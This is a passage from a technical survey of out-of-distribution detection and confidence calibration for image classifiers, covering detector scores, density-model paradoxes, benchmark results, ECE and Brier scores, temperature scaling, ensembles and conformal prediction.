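On realistic test sets, the squared features made little difference. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepted an average of 51.1 per cent of the images in six unfamiliar sets as familiar. A network with a plain extra class accepted 5.7 per cent, and Rashid and colleagues' version, trained on the same assorted images, accepted 6.0 per cent. For CIFAR-100 the figures were 77.2, 27.5 and 25.9 per cent, in the same order. The squared logit adds a guarantee about inputs that no camera produces, but the improvement on real photographs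 comes mainly from having an extra class and varied images to train it on.

### Training on blends of familiar images

Noise and assorted photographs may not include the unfamiliar images that most resemble the training data. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, generate such images from the training set. An autoencoder compresses each small training image to 256 numbers. They then use optimal transport to match a continuous cloud of random points to the compressed images with the least total squared movement. This divides the cloud into cells, one for each training image. Where two neighbouring cells belong to compressed images that point in very different directions, the match changes abruptly at the border. They select the 10 per cent of borders with the largest angles, blend the two compressed images on either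 side and decode the result into a new picture. These ambiguous pictures make up half of each training batch, and the loss pushes the network to spread its confidence on them evenly over the classes.

For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence fell from 84.2 to 13.2 per cent on house numbers, from 86.3 to 48.8 per cent on textures and from 86.0 to 64.8 per cent on CIFAR-100. The result was worse for a network trained on CIFAR-100, whose confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 56.3 to 61.9 per cent.

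Tang and colleagues also retrained networks with Hein and colleagues' two versions of noise training, and the large drop in confidence on house numbers mostly disappeared. Confidence was 71.6 per cent with simple noise and 82.2 per cent with the stronger version, compared with the 32.7 and 26.3 per cent that Hein and colleagues had reported. The two groups set up training differently, so the benefit of noise training for real photographs seems to depend heavily on the details of the set-up.

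Tang and colleagues' method increased test error from 5.79 to 7.52 per cent on CIFAR-10, from 23.03 to 27.73 per cent on CIFAR-100 and from 23.87 to 26.43 per cent on ImageNet, contrary to their statement that it does not sacrifice accuracy. The benefit was also much smaller on ImageNet. At the same 95 per cent threshold as before, the share of unfamiliar plant and animal photographs that passed fell from 52.8 to 49.2 per cent, but the share of textures that passed rose slightly.

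On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the retrained network's average confidence rose from 79.7 to 88.9 per cent while its accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.6 per cent, leaving a gap of more than 15 points. Tang and colleagues report an average calibration error of only 2.7 points for this network. That error cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

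## Can unfamiliar inputs be detected?

Retraining networks to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs has had mixed results, so many researchers leave the network unchanged and add a detector. A detector scores each input and flags it if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. Its designer usually sets the threshold using only familiar inputs, for example so that 95 per cent of them pass. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors for trained classifiers. The detectors differ mainly in which of the network's numbers they use.

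### Four kinds of score

The simplest score is the network's confidence, the largest of the softmax probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ. Using it as a detector assumes that the network will not assign a high probability to any one class when the input is unfamiliar.

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which could help to identify unfamiliar inputs. The energy score keeps it:

*E* = −ln(exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ)).

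The energy score treats inputs with low energy as familiar. For the cat, car and frog logits of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7, the energy is −5.24. Subtracting 5 from all three logits leaves the confidence at 87 per cent but raises the energy to −0.24. The score assumes that familiar inputs produce larger logits than unfamiliar ones. Magnified inputs can break this assumption, because their largest logit usually keeps growing as the magnification increases.

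The other two scores use the features, the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features *h* are from the nearest class average:

*M* = min over classes *c* of (*h* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average of the features over the training images of class *c*, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary around these averages. Dividing by Σ makes a difference from the class average count for more in directions where the training features vary little. If one feature has a variance of 4 and another 0.04, and the two vary independently, a difference of 1 adds 0.25 to the score for the first feature and 25 for the second. The score is based on the assumption that each class forms one ellipsoidal cloud and, in the usual version, that all the clouds have the same shape.

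The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from *h* to the *k*-th closest training example in feature space. It assumes nothing about the shape of a class, but it needs enough training examples to cover the region that familiar inputs occupy. A *k* above 1 prevents a single odd training image from making an unusual input look familiar.

### Why detectors compare features instead of pixels

The pixel-by-pixel distance between images is a poor measure of how familiar an input is, because it also counts irrelevant differences such as an object's position in the frame. A trained network reduces many of these differences and enlarges differences that separate its classes. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that an input can be close to others in pixel space but far from them in a learned feature space.

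Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* that the raw activity inside a modern network can have more than a million dimensions, which makes distance-based methods work less well, so they compress it before comparing inputs. Compression cannot restore information that the network has already discarded. Feature overlap, in which different inputs produce nearly the same features, therefore limits every score based on those features.

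Another weakness of the Mahalanobis score is that it rates the class average as the most familiar point, even though few or no training examples may fall near it in high dimensions. If a class's features followed a bell curve in 512 dimensions, most training examples would have a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 512 from the average, give or take 32, and almost none would be close to it.

### When low density is the wrong alarm

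Another approach is to train a generative model to estimate a probability density over all possible images. A system could then refuse to classify any input with low density, as Bishop proposed in 1994.

Flagging low-density inputs as unfamiliar can fail even when the density is known exactly. Suppose that familiar inputs follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions. The density is highest at the centre, but almost all familiar inputs lie in a thin shell about 55.4 away from it. Now suppose that unfamiliar inputs follow a Gaussian with the same centre but a variance of 0.8 in each dimension. They lie about 49.6 from the centre, which is eight standard deviations below the average distance for familiar inputs. Their density under the familiar Gaussian is typically 10^133 times that of a familiar input, so the rule would miss practically all of them.

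In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found the same failure with real images. They used CIFAR-10 to train Glow, a generative model that turns images into Gaussian noise through reversible steps. They measured density in bits per dimension, the average number of bits an ideal compression program based on the model would need for each number in an image. Fewer bits mean higher density. CIFAR-10 test images needed 3.46 bits, while images of house numbers needed 2.39. Over the 3,072 numbers in an image, this difference makes a typical house-number image's density about 10^994 times higher than a typical CIFAR-10 image's. Images of a single colour needed 0.59 bits.

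Two other kinds of generative model also gave house numbers the higher density, and averaging five Glow models did not correct this. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images the higher density. Although the model trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers the higher density, it never generated images that looked like them.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to a difference in variance. The two collections have roughly the same average image, but the variance of pixel values in each colour channel is 11 to 21 per cent lower in the house numbers. House numbers therefore sit inside CIFAR-10, much as the narrower Gaussian sits inside the wider one. The derivation covers only a restricted version of Glow and uses a crude approximation, but it correctly predicts that making images greyer raises their density.

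*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation. Probability is density multiplied by volume, so a region with very little volume can have high density and almost no probability. Suppose a model of three-dimensional data puts a thousandth of its probability on a thin line and the rest on a separate thin sheet. If the line is 1 unit long, the sheet is 1 unit on each side, and both are 0.0001 units thick, the line is about ten times as dense as the sheet, yet only one sample in a thousand comes from it. Simple images such as house numbers vary in fewer ways than photographs do, so the model can give them high density without ever generating them. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an input only if its density is high and the model's density extends in many directions around it. They report that this method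 matches or beats other detectors built on the same generative models.

Researchers still disagree about the main cause. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) summarises three proposed causes: the thin shell, errors in the fitted model, and models responding to fine texture more than to content. All three can be partly right. CIFAR-10 contains no house numbers, so a model that gives them high density is probably wrong, but ordinary training barely penalises errors in a region with almost no probability. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) asks why anyone who distrusts a neural classifier on unfamiliar data should trust a neural density model on the same data.

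Density identifies many images that differ plainly from the training data. In *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022), a generative model trained on Fashion MNIST had an AUROC of at least 99.8 per cent on house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs and noise, but only 16.5 per cent on MNIST digits, far below the 50 per cent expected by chance. An existing correction for the complexity of each image raised the AUROC on digits to 93.2 per cent but lowered it on noise to 49.0 per cent.

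### Testing for typical density

If familiar inputs lie in a shell, an unusually high density should raise an alarm as well as an unusually low one. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built a test on this idea. For a batch of *M* inputs it calculates

|(1/*M*)·(−ln *p*(*x*₁) − … − ln *p*(*x*_M)) − *H*|,

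where *p* is the model's density and *H* is the entropy, the average of −ln *p* over samples from the model. The researchers estimated *H* from the training images. They then drew many batches from familiar images held back from training and set the threshold so that 99 per cent of these batches would pass.

For a single input and a standard Gaussian, the formula becomes ½·|*d* − ‖*x*‖²|. In 3,072 dimensions, an ordinary sample typically scores about 39 or less. The centre scores 1,536, and the inputs with a variance of 0.8 score about 307, so the test detects both.

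The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches that the test caught using Glow. It flagged at most 2 per cent of familiar batches.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | House numbers | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

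Much of this success depends on testing inputs in batches. Averaging over a batch makes a small difference in density visible, but only if the whole batch comes from the same unfamiliar source, and a classifier often has to judge one image at a time. *SCOPED* (2025) applies typicality to single inputs, with a threshold set on familiar data. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) warns that typicality strictly requires a sequence of independent values, which may be hard to construct from limited data and an imperfect model.

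The test can fail on similar collections even when the batches are large. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it caught only about 20 per cent of CIFAR-100 batches of 150 images. A likelier reason than the one Nalisnick and colleagues give is that photographs in the two collections have similar density. They attribute the result to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two collections have different classes. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave faces and both CIFAR collections almost the same range of densities, so no density threshold could separate them.

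An input can also have the right density and still be atypical in other ways. For the standard Gaussian, a point with one coordinate of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else passes the test perfectly, although such a sample would almost never occur. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) makes a related criticism of typicality and several other remedies, which all reduce the model's information to one or a few numbers.

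### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect model of the data would not be enough to determine which inputs are unusual. Density is probability per unit of volume, so rewriting the same data in other coordinates changes the density by stretching some regions and squeezing others.

Suppose an image's brightness *x*, between 0 and 1, has density 2*x*. A value of 0.9 then has density 1.8 and a value of 0.1 has density 0.2, so 0.1 looks more unusual. Storing *x*² instead changes the densities but not the images or their probabilities, and both values now have density 1. If the file stores *x*⁴, the densities are 0.62 for the bright value and 50 for the dark one, so the bright value looks more unusual.

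Similar changes of coordinates can give every input the same density in data with many dimensions, in which case the typicality test accepts everything. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that detection by density depends on unstated assumptions about which coordinates are meaningful, and that researchers should state them. Using a classifier's features, for example, assumes that the differences that separate the training classes also matter for recognising unfamiliar inputs.

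### Which detector works best?

No detector performs best in every case. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (November 2025), Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 detection scores on two main types of network. They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, from scratch in three ways, and adapted a pre-trained vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and a small version of ImageNet.

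One comparison of scores used six collections of unfamiliar images, grouped as near, middle or far by their distance from the familiar images in CLIP's feature space. It measured the remaining risk of a wrong answer as each score was used to reject more inputs. The researchers repeated training with five random seeds and looked for groups of leading scores with no statistically significant difference between them.

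On VGG-13, energy and the largest logit did best for near collections. For collections less like the training data, the best scores were based on the geometry of the features, such as the angle to a class average or the distance to the decision boundary in feature space. On the vision transformer, no single family of scores did best for near collections. For middle and far ones, many of the best scores measured how much of an input's features lies outside the main directions in which training features vary. Scores based on softmax probabilities were best only at identifying wrong answers on familiar images.

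Part of the difference comes from how each network arranges its features. In VGG-13, the features of each class clustered closely around their average, which lined up with the weights for that class. This arrangement suits scores that compare an input with class averages. The vision transformer's features were much less orderly.

When features were scaled to the same length before calculating the Mahalanobis score, the result beat the original score in 93 per cent of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61 per cent on the vision transformer. The scaled version was rarely in the leading group, but on ImageNet it was the best score in 34 per cent of cases, more often than any other.

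Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to choose detectors using only measurements of the training features. Selections learned on VGG-13 worked well on ResNet-18, where the gap between the shortlist's best score and the best available score was 55 to 80 per cent smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed choice. On ImageNet networks and vision transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well as the selected one. The comparison therefore supports testing several detectors on the network being used, but does not offer a general rule for picking one. Its rankings also do not measure how many unfamiliar images even the best detector misses.

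### Near misses

*Fi-ImageNet-1k*, published in September 2026, provides such figures for very difficult images. Rozumnyi and colleagues started with 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Two people examined each image using image searches and AI descriptions, and a third joined when they disagreed. They kept 655 images that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. More than half show a close relative of the original label, such as another breed or species.

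They paired eight classifiers with the 21 detectors and set each threshold to accept 95 per cent of familiar images. The best pair still accepted 64.4 per cent of unfamiliar images. For the weakest classifier, a ResNet-50, the best detector accepted 80.2 per cent. Versions of the Mahalanobis score that use scaled features did best for six of the eight classifiers, usually by a small margin.

The table shows how much harder these images are to detect than those in other collections. It gives the best detector's result on each collection for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers.

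| Unfamiliar images | Share accepted as familiar |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| Eleven older collections, cleaned and combined | 12.2% |
| NINCO, checked image by image | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD, checked image by image | 18.8% |
| IN1k-OOD, the hardest older collection | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Near misses are much harder to detect than most plainly different images. With 655 images, the uncertainty is below 4 percentage points, far less than the gap between near misses and the other collections. But these images had already misled the people who built ImageNet, so they are probably harder than a random sample of near misses. All the figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best detector after seeing the results.

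Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight vision-language models, which match an image to written class names. With only the 1,000 familiar names, the best models accepted 71.8 per cent of the unfamiliar images. The researchers then added names of unfamiliar things and scored each image by the share of its total similarity that fell on the familiar names. With a combination of dictionary words and close relatives generated by a language model, the best result was 51.2 per cent. When the added names were the correct labels of the test images, the best result fell to 6.0 per cent. A real detector could not have those labels in advance, but the result shows that the model's features contained enough information to separate most of the images when the right alternative names were available for comparison.

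### Most alarms can be false

A detector that performs well on a benchmark can still give mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of them and 5 per cent of the familiar ones. It would flag 90 unfamiliar inputs and 495 familiar ones, so about 85 per cent of its alarms would be false.

| | Unfamiliar | Familiar | Total |
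|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15 per cent, are correct, and the detector misses 10 unfamiliar inputs. Most alarms are false because 5 per cent of the familiar inputs is still far more than the total number of unfamiliar ones. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent, with the detector still catching 90 unfamiliar inputs. If 10 per cent of the inputs were unfamiliar, two-thirds of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

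The AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it compares pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input, regardless of how rare either kind is. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) criticises time-series benchmarks on similar grounds. It argues that the chance of an anomaly is only slightly above zero in most real settings, yet anomalies make up more than half of the test data in some benchmark examples.

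If the 100 unfamiliar inputs were near misses as hard to detect as those in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the best classifier and detector would catch about 36 of them at the same false-alarm rate. Only about 7 per cent of the alarms would be for unfamiliar inputs.

### Detectors have boundaries too

A detector scores each input and uses a threshold to classify it as familiar or unfamiliar. An attacker who can calculate how the score changes with each pixel value can search for a small change that moves the score across the threshold, as with any other classifier. To fool both the original classifier and the detector, the attacker has to produce a wrong label and a score that the detector accepts as familiar.

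Requiring an attack to evade a detector as well as fool the network may rule out very few attacks, because a detector's score, like a network's confidence, barely changes along thousands of directions, and many of these may still change the label. Capelli and colleagues note that attackers can design changes to evade detectors that compare an image with filtered copies of itself. Collections of ordinary photographs do not include such attacks, so a detector with a low miss rate on them could still miss most deliberate attacks.

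## What does a stated confidence of 95 per cent mean?

A user whose input has passed a detector still has to decide how far to believe the classifier's answer. If the classifier is calibrated, 95 of every 100 answers with a confidence of 95 per cent are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = *p*) = *p* for every *p* between 0 and 1,

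where Y is the true class, Ŷ the network's answer and P̂ its confidence. A stricter version, full calibration, applies to the whole list of probabilities. If a fully calibrated network gives "dog" 20 per cent, the picture shows a dog one time in five, even when "dog" is not its answer.

### Comparing confidence with results

An exact confidence such as 0.9514 may occur only once in a test set, so researchers group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers against average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the classifier is calibrated and below it if the classifier is overconfident. The table shows invented results for 1,000 answers.

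| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 700 | 97% | 92% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average difference, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*n*)·|accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

Here the ECE is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6 points. Putting all 1,000 answers into one group would give only 5 points, because the underconfident answers would partly cancel the overconfident ones. The ECE therefore depends on how the researcher groups the answers.

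The Brier score is calculated for each input separately, so the inputs don't have to be grouped. It is the sum of the squared differences between the network's probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. It ranges from 0, the best score, to 2, the worst. In the earlier example, the network gave cat, car and frog probabilities of 0.130, 0.869 and 0.001. If the photograph shows a car, the score is 0.130² + 0.131² + 0.001², or about 0.03. If it shows a cat, the score is about 1.51.

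A classifier gets its best average Brier score by giving the true probabilities. If one of two classes is right 70 per cent of the time, giving it a probability of 0.70 scores 0.42 on average, while giving it 0.95 scores a worse 0.545. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper score.

### A property of averages

Suppose a two-class classifier gives 1,000 answers, each with a confidence of 95 per cent. It is right on 891 of the 900 familiar inputs (99 per cent) and 59 of the 100 unfamiliar ones (59 per cent). In total, 950 of the 1,000 answers are right, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

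Calibration, however, describes all the answers that share a confidence, taken together. The figure of 95 per cent is not accurate for either kind of input on its own. A user who knows that a photograph is unfamiliar should expect the answer to be right 59 per cent of the time. How well the stated confidence applies to a single answer therefore depends on what else the user knows.

A second classifier that gave the same answers with confidences of 99 and 59 per cent would also have an ECE of zero, but it would be more useful. The Brier score reflects this, falling from 0.095 to 0.066, because it measures refinement as well as calibration. Refinement is how well the probabilities separate cases with different outcomes.

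### How networks became overconfident

Guo and colleagues cite a 2005 study that found neural networks to be typically well calibrated on problems with two classes. By 2017 this was no longer true. They compared LeNet, a 5-layer network designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

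Their explanation is that a large network that already classifies almost every training image correctly can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence in those answers, but its accuracy on new images does not justify the extra confidence. During one training run, the network's error on test images fell from 29 to 27 per cent, while its probabilities for the same images got worse, as measured by the average loss. Guo and colleagues also found that calibration worsened with greater depth and width and with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights, though they do not claim that these changes caused it.

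Some newer designs do not follow the trend. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that vision transformers tend to be better calibrated than convolutional networks on familiar data, according to Dogah's summary in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026).

### Temperature scaling

The usual correction divides all the logits by one number, the temperature *T*:

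1. Train the network and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on labelled images that were not used for training, and store the logits.
3. For a trial value of *T*, divide the logits by *T*, apply softmax and calculate the average loss.
4. Search for the *T* with the lowest loss.
5. Divide the logits of every new input by that *T*.

Suppose a two-class classifier always has a gap of 4 between its logits, so its confidence is 98 per cent, but it is right only 88 per cent of the time. The loss is lowest at a temperature of about 2, which halves the gap and lowers the confidence to 88 per cent. A temperature of 1 would leave the confidence unchanged, and *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that the fitted temperature is typically above 1 because networks are commonly overconfident.

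The largest logit stays the largest after the division, so the answers and the accuracy do not change. The method has only one adjustable number, so it is also unlikely to fit chance patterns in a small set of images. But one number cannot correct every pattern of error. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, describe a network that is right half the time when its stated confidence is 60 per cent, and 99 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 90 per cent. Lowering the 60 requires a temperature above 1, but raising the 90 requires a temperature below 1.

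### Which correction works best?

*CalArena*, published in May 2026, is the largest comparison of such corrections so far. It covers 1,791 pairings of a trained model with a dataset, and tests 19 methods on problems with two classes and 19 on problems with more. Only 41 pairings involve images, and the rest use tabular data, such as rows in a spreadsheet. For each pairing, Berta and colleagues fitted every method to one set of predictions and measured the change in Brier score on another.

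They rank methods by Brier score because a useless correction can score well on ECE. A method that ignored the input and always gave each class its overall frequency would be roughly calibrated, but its predictions would not distinguish one case from another. A correction applied to finished predictions cannot improve their refinement, so any improvement in the Brier score must come from better calibration, and any loss of refinement worsens the score.

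For two classes, the methods that performed best on average fit a smooth curve with two or three adjustable numbers to the model's probabilities. For more classes, structured matrix scaling performed best. It calculates each new logit from the logarithms of all the old probabilities, with penalties that limit this flexibility unless the data support it. Plain matrix scaling has just as many adjustable numbers but weaker restraints, and it did not improve substantially on temperature scaling.

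How much recalibration can help depends on the model. On six image collections with more than two classes, structured matrix scaling beat about 95 per cent of its competitors on average, while leaving the predictions unchanged beat fewer than 20 per cent. On the tabular problems with several classes, the most advanced models gained almost nothing from any method. The table shows average changes for image classifiers, where a positive number is an improvement.

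| Images and method | Brier score | ECE, points | Accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six collections, structured matrix scaling | +0.052 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
| Six collections, temperature scaling | +0.041 | +8.6 | 0 |
| Six collections, equal-sized groups | −0.051 | +6.7 | −10.9 |
| ImageNet, ensemble temperature scaling | +0.004 | +3.8 | 0 |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | +0.003 | +3.2 | 0 |
| ImageNet, equal-sized groups | −0.651 | +2.8 | −73.7 |

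Ensemble temperature scaling blends the corrected probabilities with the original ones and an equal probability for every class. It came first on ImageNet, where structured matrix scaling would need about a million parameters.

The last row shows how misleading ECE can be. For each class, the method sorts the images into ten equal groups by their probability for that class, then replaces the probability with the share of the group that belongs to the class. Each ImageNet class makes up about a thousandth of the images, and each group holds a tenth of them. Even if every image of a class lands in the same group, the class's share of that group is only about 1 per cent. The method therefore removes nearly all the differences between the class probabilities, which destroys the accuracy. ECE still improves because the confidence is now very low too.

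### When people disagree about the label

These methods treat one label per input as the truth. If 60 of 100 people read a sentence one way and 40 another, the data usually include only the majority's answer.

In July 2026, Dogah tested temperature scaling on two datasets that preserve disagreement between human labellers. One has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. The other, ChaosNLI, has 100 judgements for each ambiguous sentence pair on whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. He fitted one temperature to single labels and another directly to the spread of human answers, then compared their Brier scores against that spread.

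The temperature fitted to single labels did worse for all nine combinations of model and data. The difference was only 0.002 to 0.003 for images but 0.045 to 0.134 for sentences. The better temperature was about 1.3 times as high for images and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for sentences, so fitting to single labels had left the language models much too confident.

Disagreement may not be the whole cause. Dogah fitted the second temperature to half of the test collection and the first to separate validation data. For five of the six language results, the second temperature also gave a lower ECE against the majority's answers, in one case 4 points compared with 24. If disagreement were the only problem, the first temperature, which was fitted to single labels, should have done better on that measure. Part of the difference probably arises because ChaosNLI's sentences are harder than the ones used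 to fit the first temperature. The models were also small, with at most 340 million weights.

### Better calibration, worse ranking

People often use a model's confidence to decide which answers a person should check, which depends on right answers having higher confidence than wrong ones. Improving calibration can damage this ranking. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical classifier that assigns 70 per cent to every "malignant" answer and 80 per cent to every "benign" one, because those are its success rates for the two answers. The classifier is well calibrated, but a doctor can no longer use its confidence to tell which "malignant" answers are doubtful.

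They found a milder version of this with label smoothing, which trains a network to give the correct class a probability somewhat below 100 per cent. On a version of CIFAR-100 with classes of unequal size, label smoothing cut the ECE from 21.7 to 9.2 points, but the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones fell from 94.0 to 92.1 per cent. On the ordinary CIFAR-100, it hardly changed the AUROC and worsened calibration, raising the ECE from 6.0 to 11.0 points.

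Temperature scaling did not lower the AUROC in their tests, but it can change how answers rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. Suppose image A has one class close behind its top label, with a logit gap of 2, and the other classes are far behind. Image B has nine classes tied for second, each with a gap of 4.3. The confidence is 88 per cent for A and 89 per cent for B. At a temperature of 2, it falls to 73 per cent for A and 49 per cent for B. A now ranks above B because the higher temperature raises the probability of each of B's nine other classes, which together reach 51 per cent.

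### When the images change

A temperature fitted to familiar images makes confidence match accuracy on those images. If the images get harder, accuracy can fall faster than confidence. In the example with a logit gap of 4, suppose the gap stays the same but accuracy drops from 88 to 70 per cent. The right temperature is now 4.7, but the classifier still uses 2, so its stated confidence is 18 points too high. Finding the new temperature requires labels for the new images.

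Dogah cites a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, as showing that calibration gets worse under such a shift even where models keep some of their accuracy. The newest comparable results are in *Calibration in One Go*, by Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, published in October 2026. They trained 101-layer ResNets on three collections and tested them on damaged CIFAR images and rotated house numbers. Damaging or rotating the images does not change their correct labels.

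Brier scores rise when accuracy falls, even if calibration is perfect, so the table's last column gives, for comparison, the score of a classifier that has the same accuracy, assigns each answer a confidence equal to that accuracy, and splits the remaining probability evenly among the other classes.

| Test images | Accuracy | Brier, uncorrected | Brier, temperature scaling | Brier, constant confidence |
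|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, damaged | 74.3% | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.0% | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-100, damaged | 45.9% | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| House numbers | 95.8% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| House numbers, rotated | 47.0% | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Temperature scaling beats the constant on familiar images in all three collections. It is clearly worse than the constant on rotated house numbers and slightly worse on damaged CIFAR-100 images. Its confidences in those two tests are so inflated that a user would do better to ignore them and use one average, if that average were known. Temperature scaling still improves on the uncorrected network in every shifted test.

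Kalampalikis and colleagues propose training the correcting layer along with the rest of the network, but more slowly. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images this gave a Brier score of 0.41, far better than temperature scaling, partly because accuracy rose to 70.5 per cent. But on damaged CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was only 68.8 per cent and the Brier score was 0.50, which was worse than the uncorrected network's score.

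### Several networks instead of one

Many different settings of a network's weights fit the same training images about equally well, but they may disagree about an input unlike any of those images. Training normally keeps only one setting, so any disagreement with the others is lost.

An ensemble keeps some of it by training several networks from different random starting points and averaging their probabilities. Suppose that three of five networks give a strange picture "cat" probabilities of 98, 95 and 90 per cent, while the other two give "truck" nearly all the probability and "cat" only 2 and 1 per cent. Each network has high confidence in one answer, but the average for "cat" is only 57 per cent.

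The individual answers also help to explain a low average. If all five networks give "cat" and "dog" 50 per cent each, the picture is probably ambiguous, and more networks would not help. If some are sure of "cat" and others of "dog", the training data do not determine the answer, and adding more examples might help.

Bayesian methods put this on a formal footing. They give every setting *w* of the weights a probability *p*(*w* | D), which is higher for settings that fit the training data D and a prior assumption about the weights. The probability of label *y* for input *x* is then an average over all settings:

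*p*(*y* | *x*, D) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) *p*(*w* | D) d*w*.

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights. Practical methods draw a limited number of weight settings from an approximate distribution, so how reliable the stated confidence is depends on how good the approximation is.

One such method in Kalampalikis and colleagues' comparison first trains the whole network, then retrains its final layers with a random last hidden layer, and averages ten samples. On damaged CIFAR-10 images its Brier score was 0.38, better than the 0.41 for temperature scaling. But on undamaged CIFAR-100 images its accuracy was 52.7 per cent, more than 12 points below the ordinary network's. It was also no better at detecting when images came from other collections, and for the CIFAR-10 networks its AUROC was 79 per cent, compared with 84 for the ordinary network.

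Averaging lowers confidence only where the networks disagree. Networks trained on the same images tend to learn similar features, so they can all mistake an unfamiliar object for the same familiar one. Very far from the data, where each member is almost certain by the theorem about ReLU networks, the ensemble's confidence in an answer approaches the share of members that choose it, which is 100 per cent if all five choose "cat".

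### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of labels, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. For a target of 95 per cent and 99 labelled calibration images that played no part in training, a simple version works as follows:

1. For each calibration image, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct class.
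2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 95th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new image, include every label whose score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.93, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 7 per cent. A photograph that gets 80 per cent for "dog", 15 for "cat" and 3 for "horse" has the set {dog, cat}.

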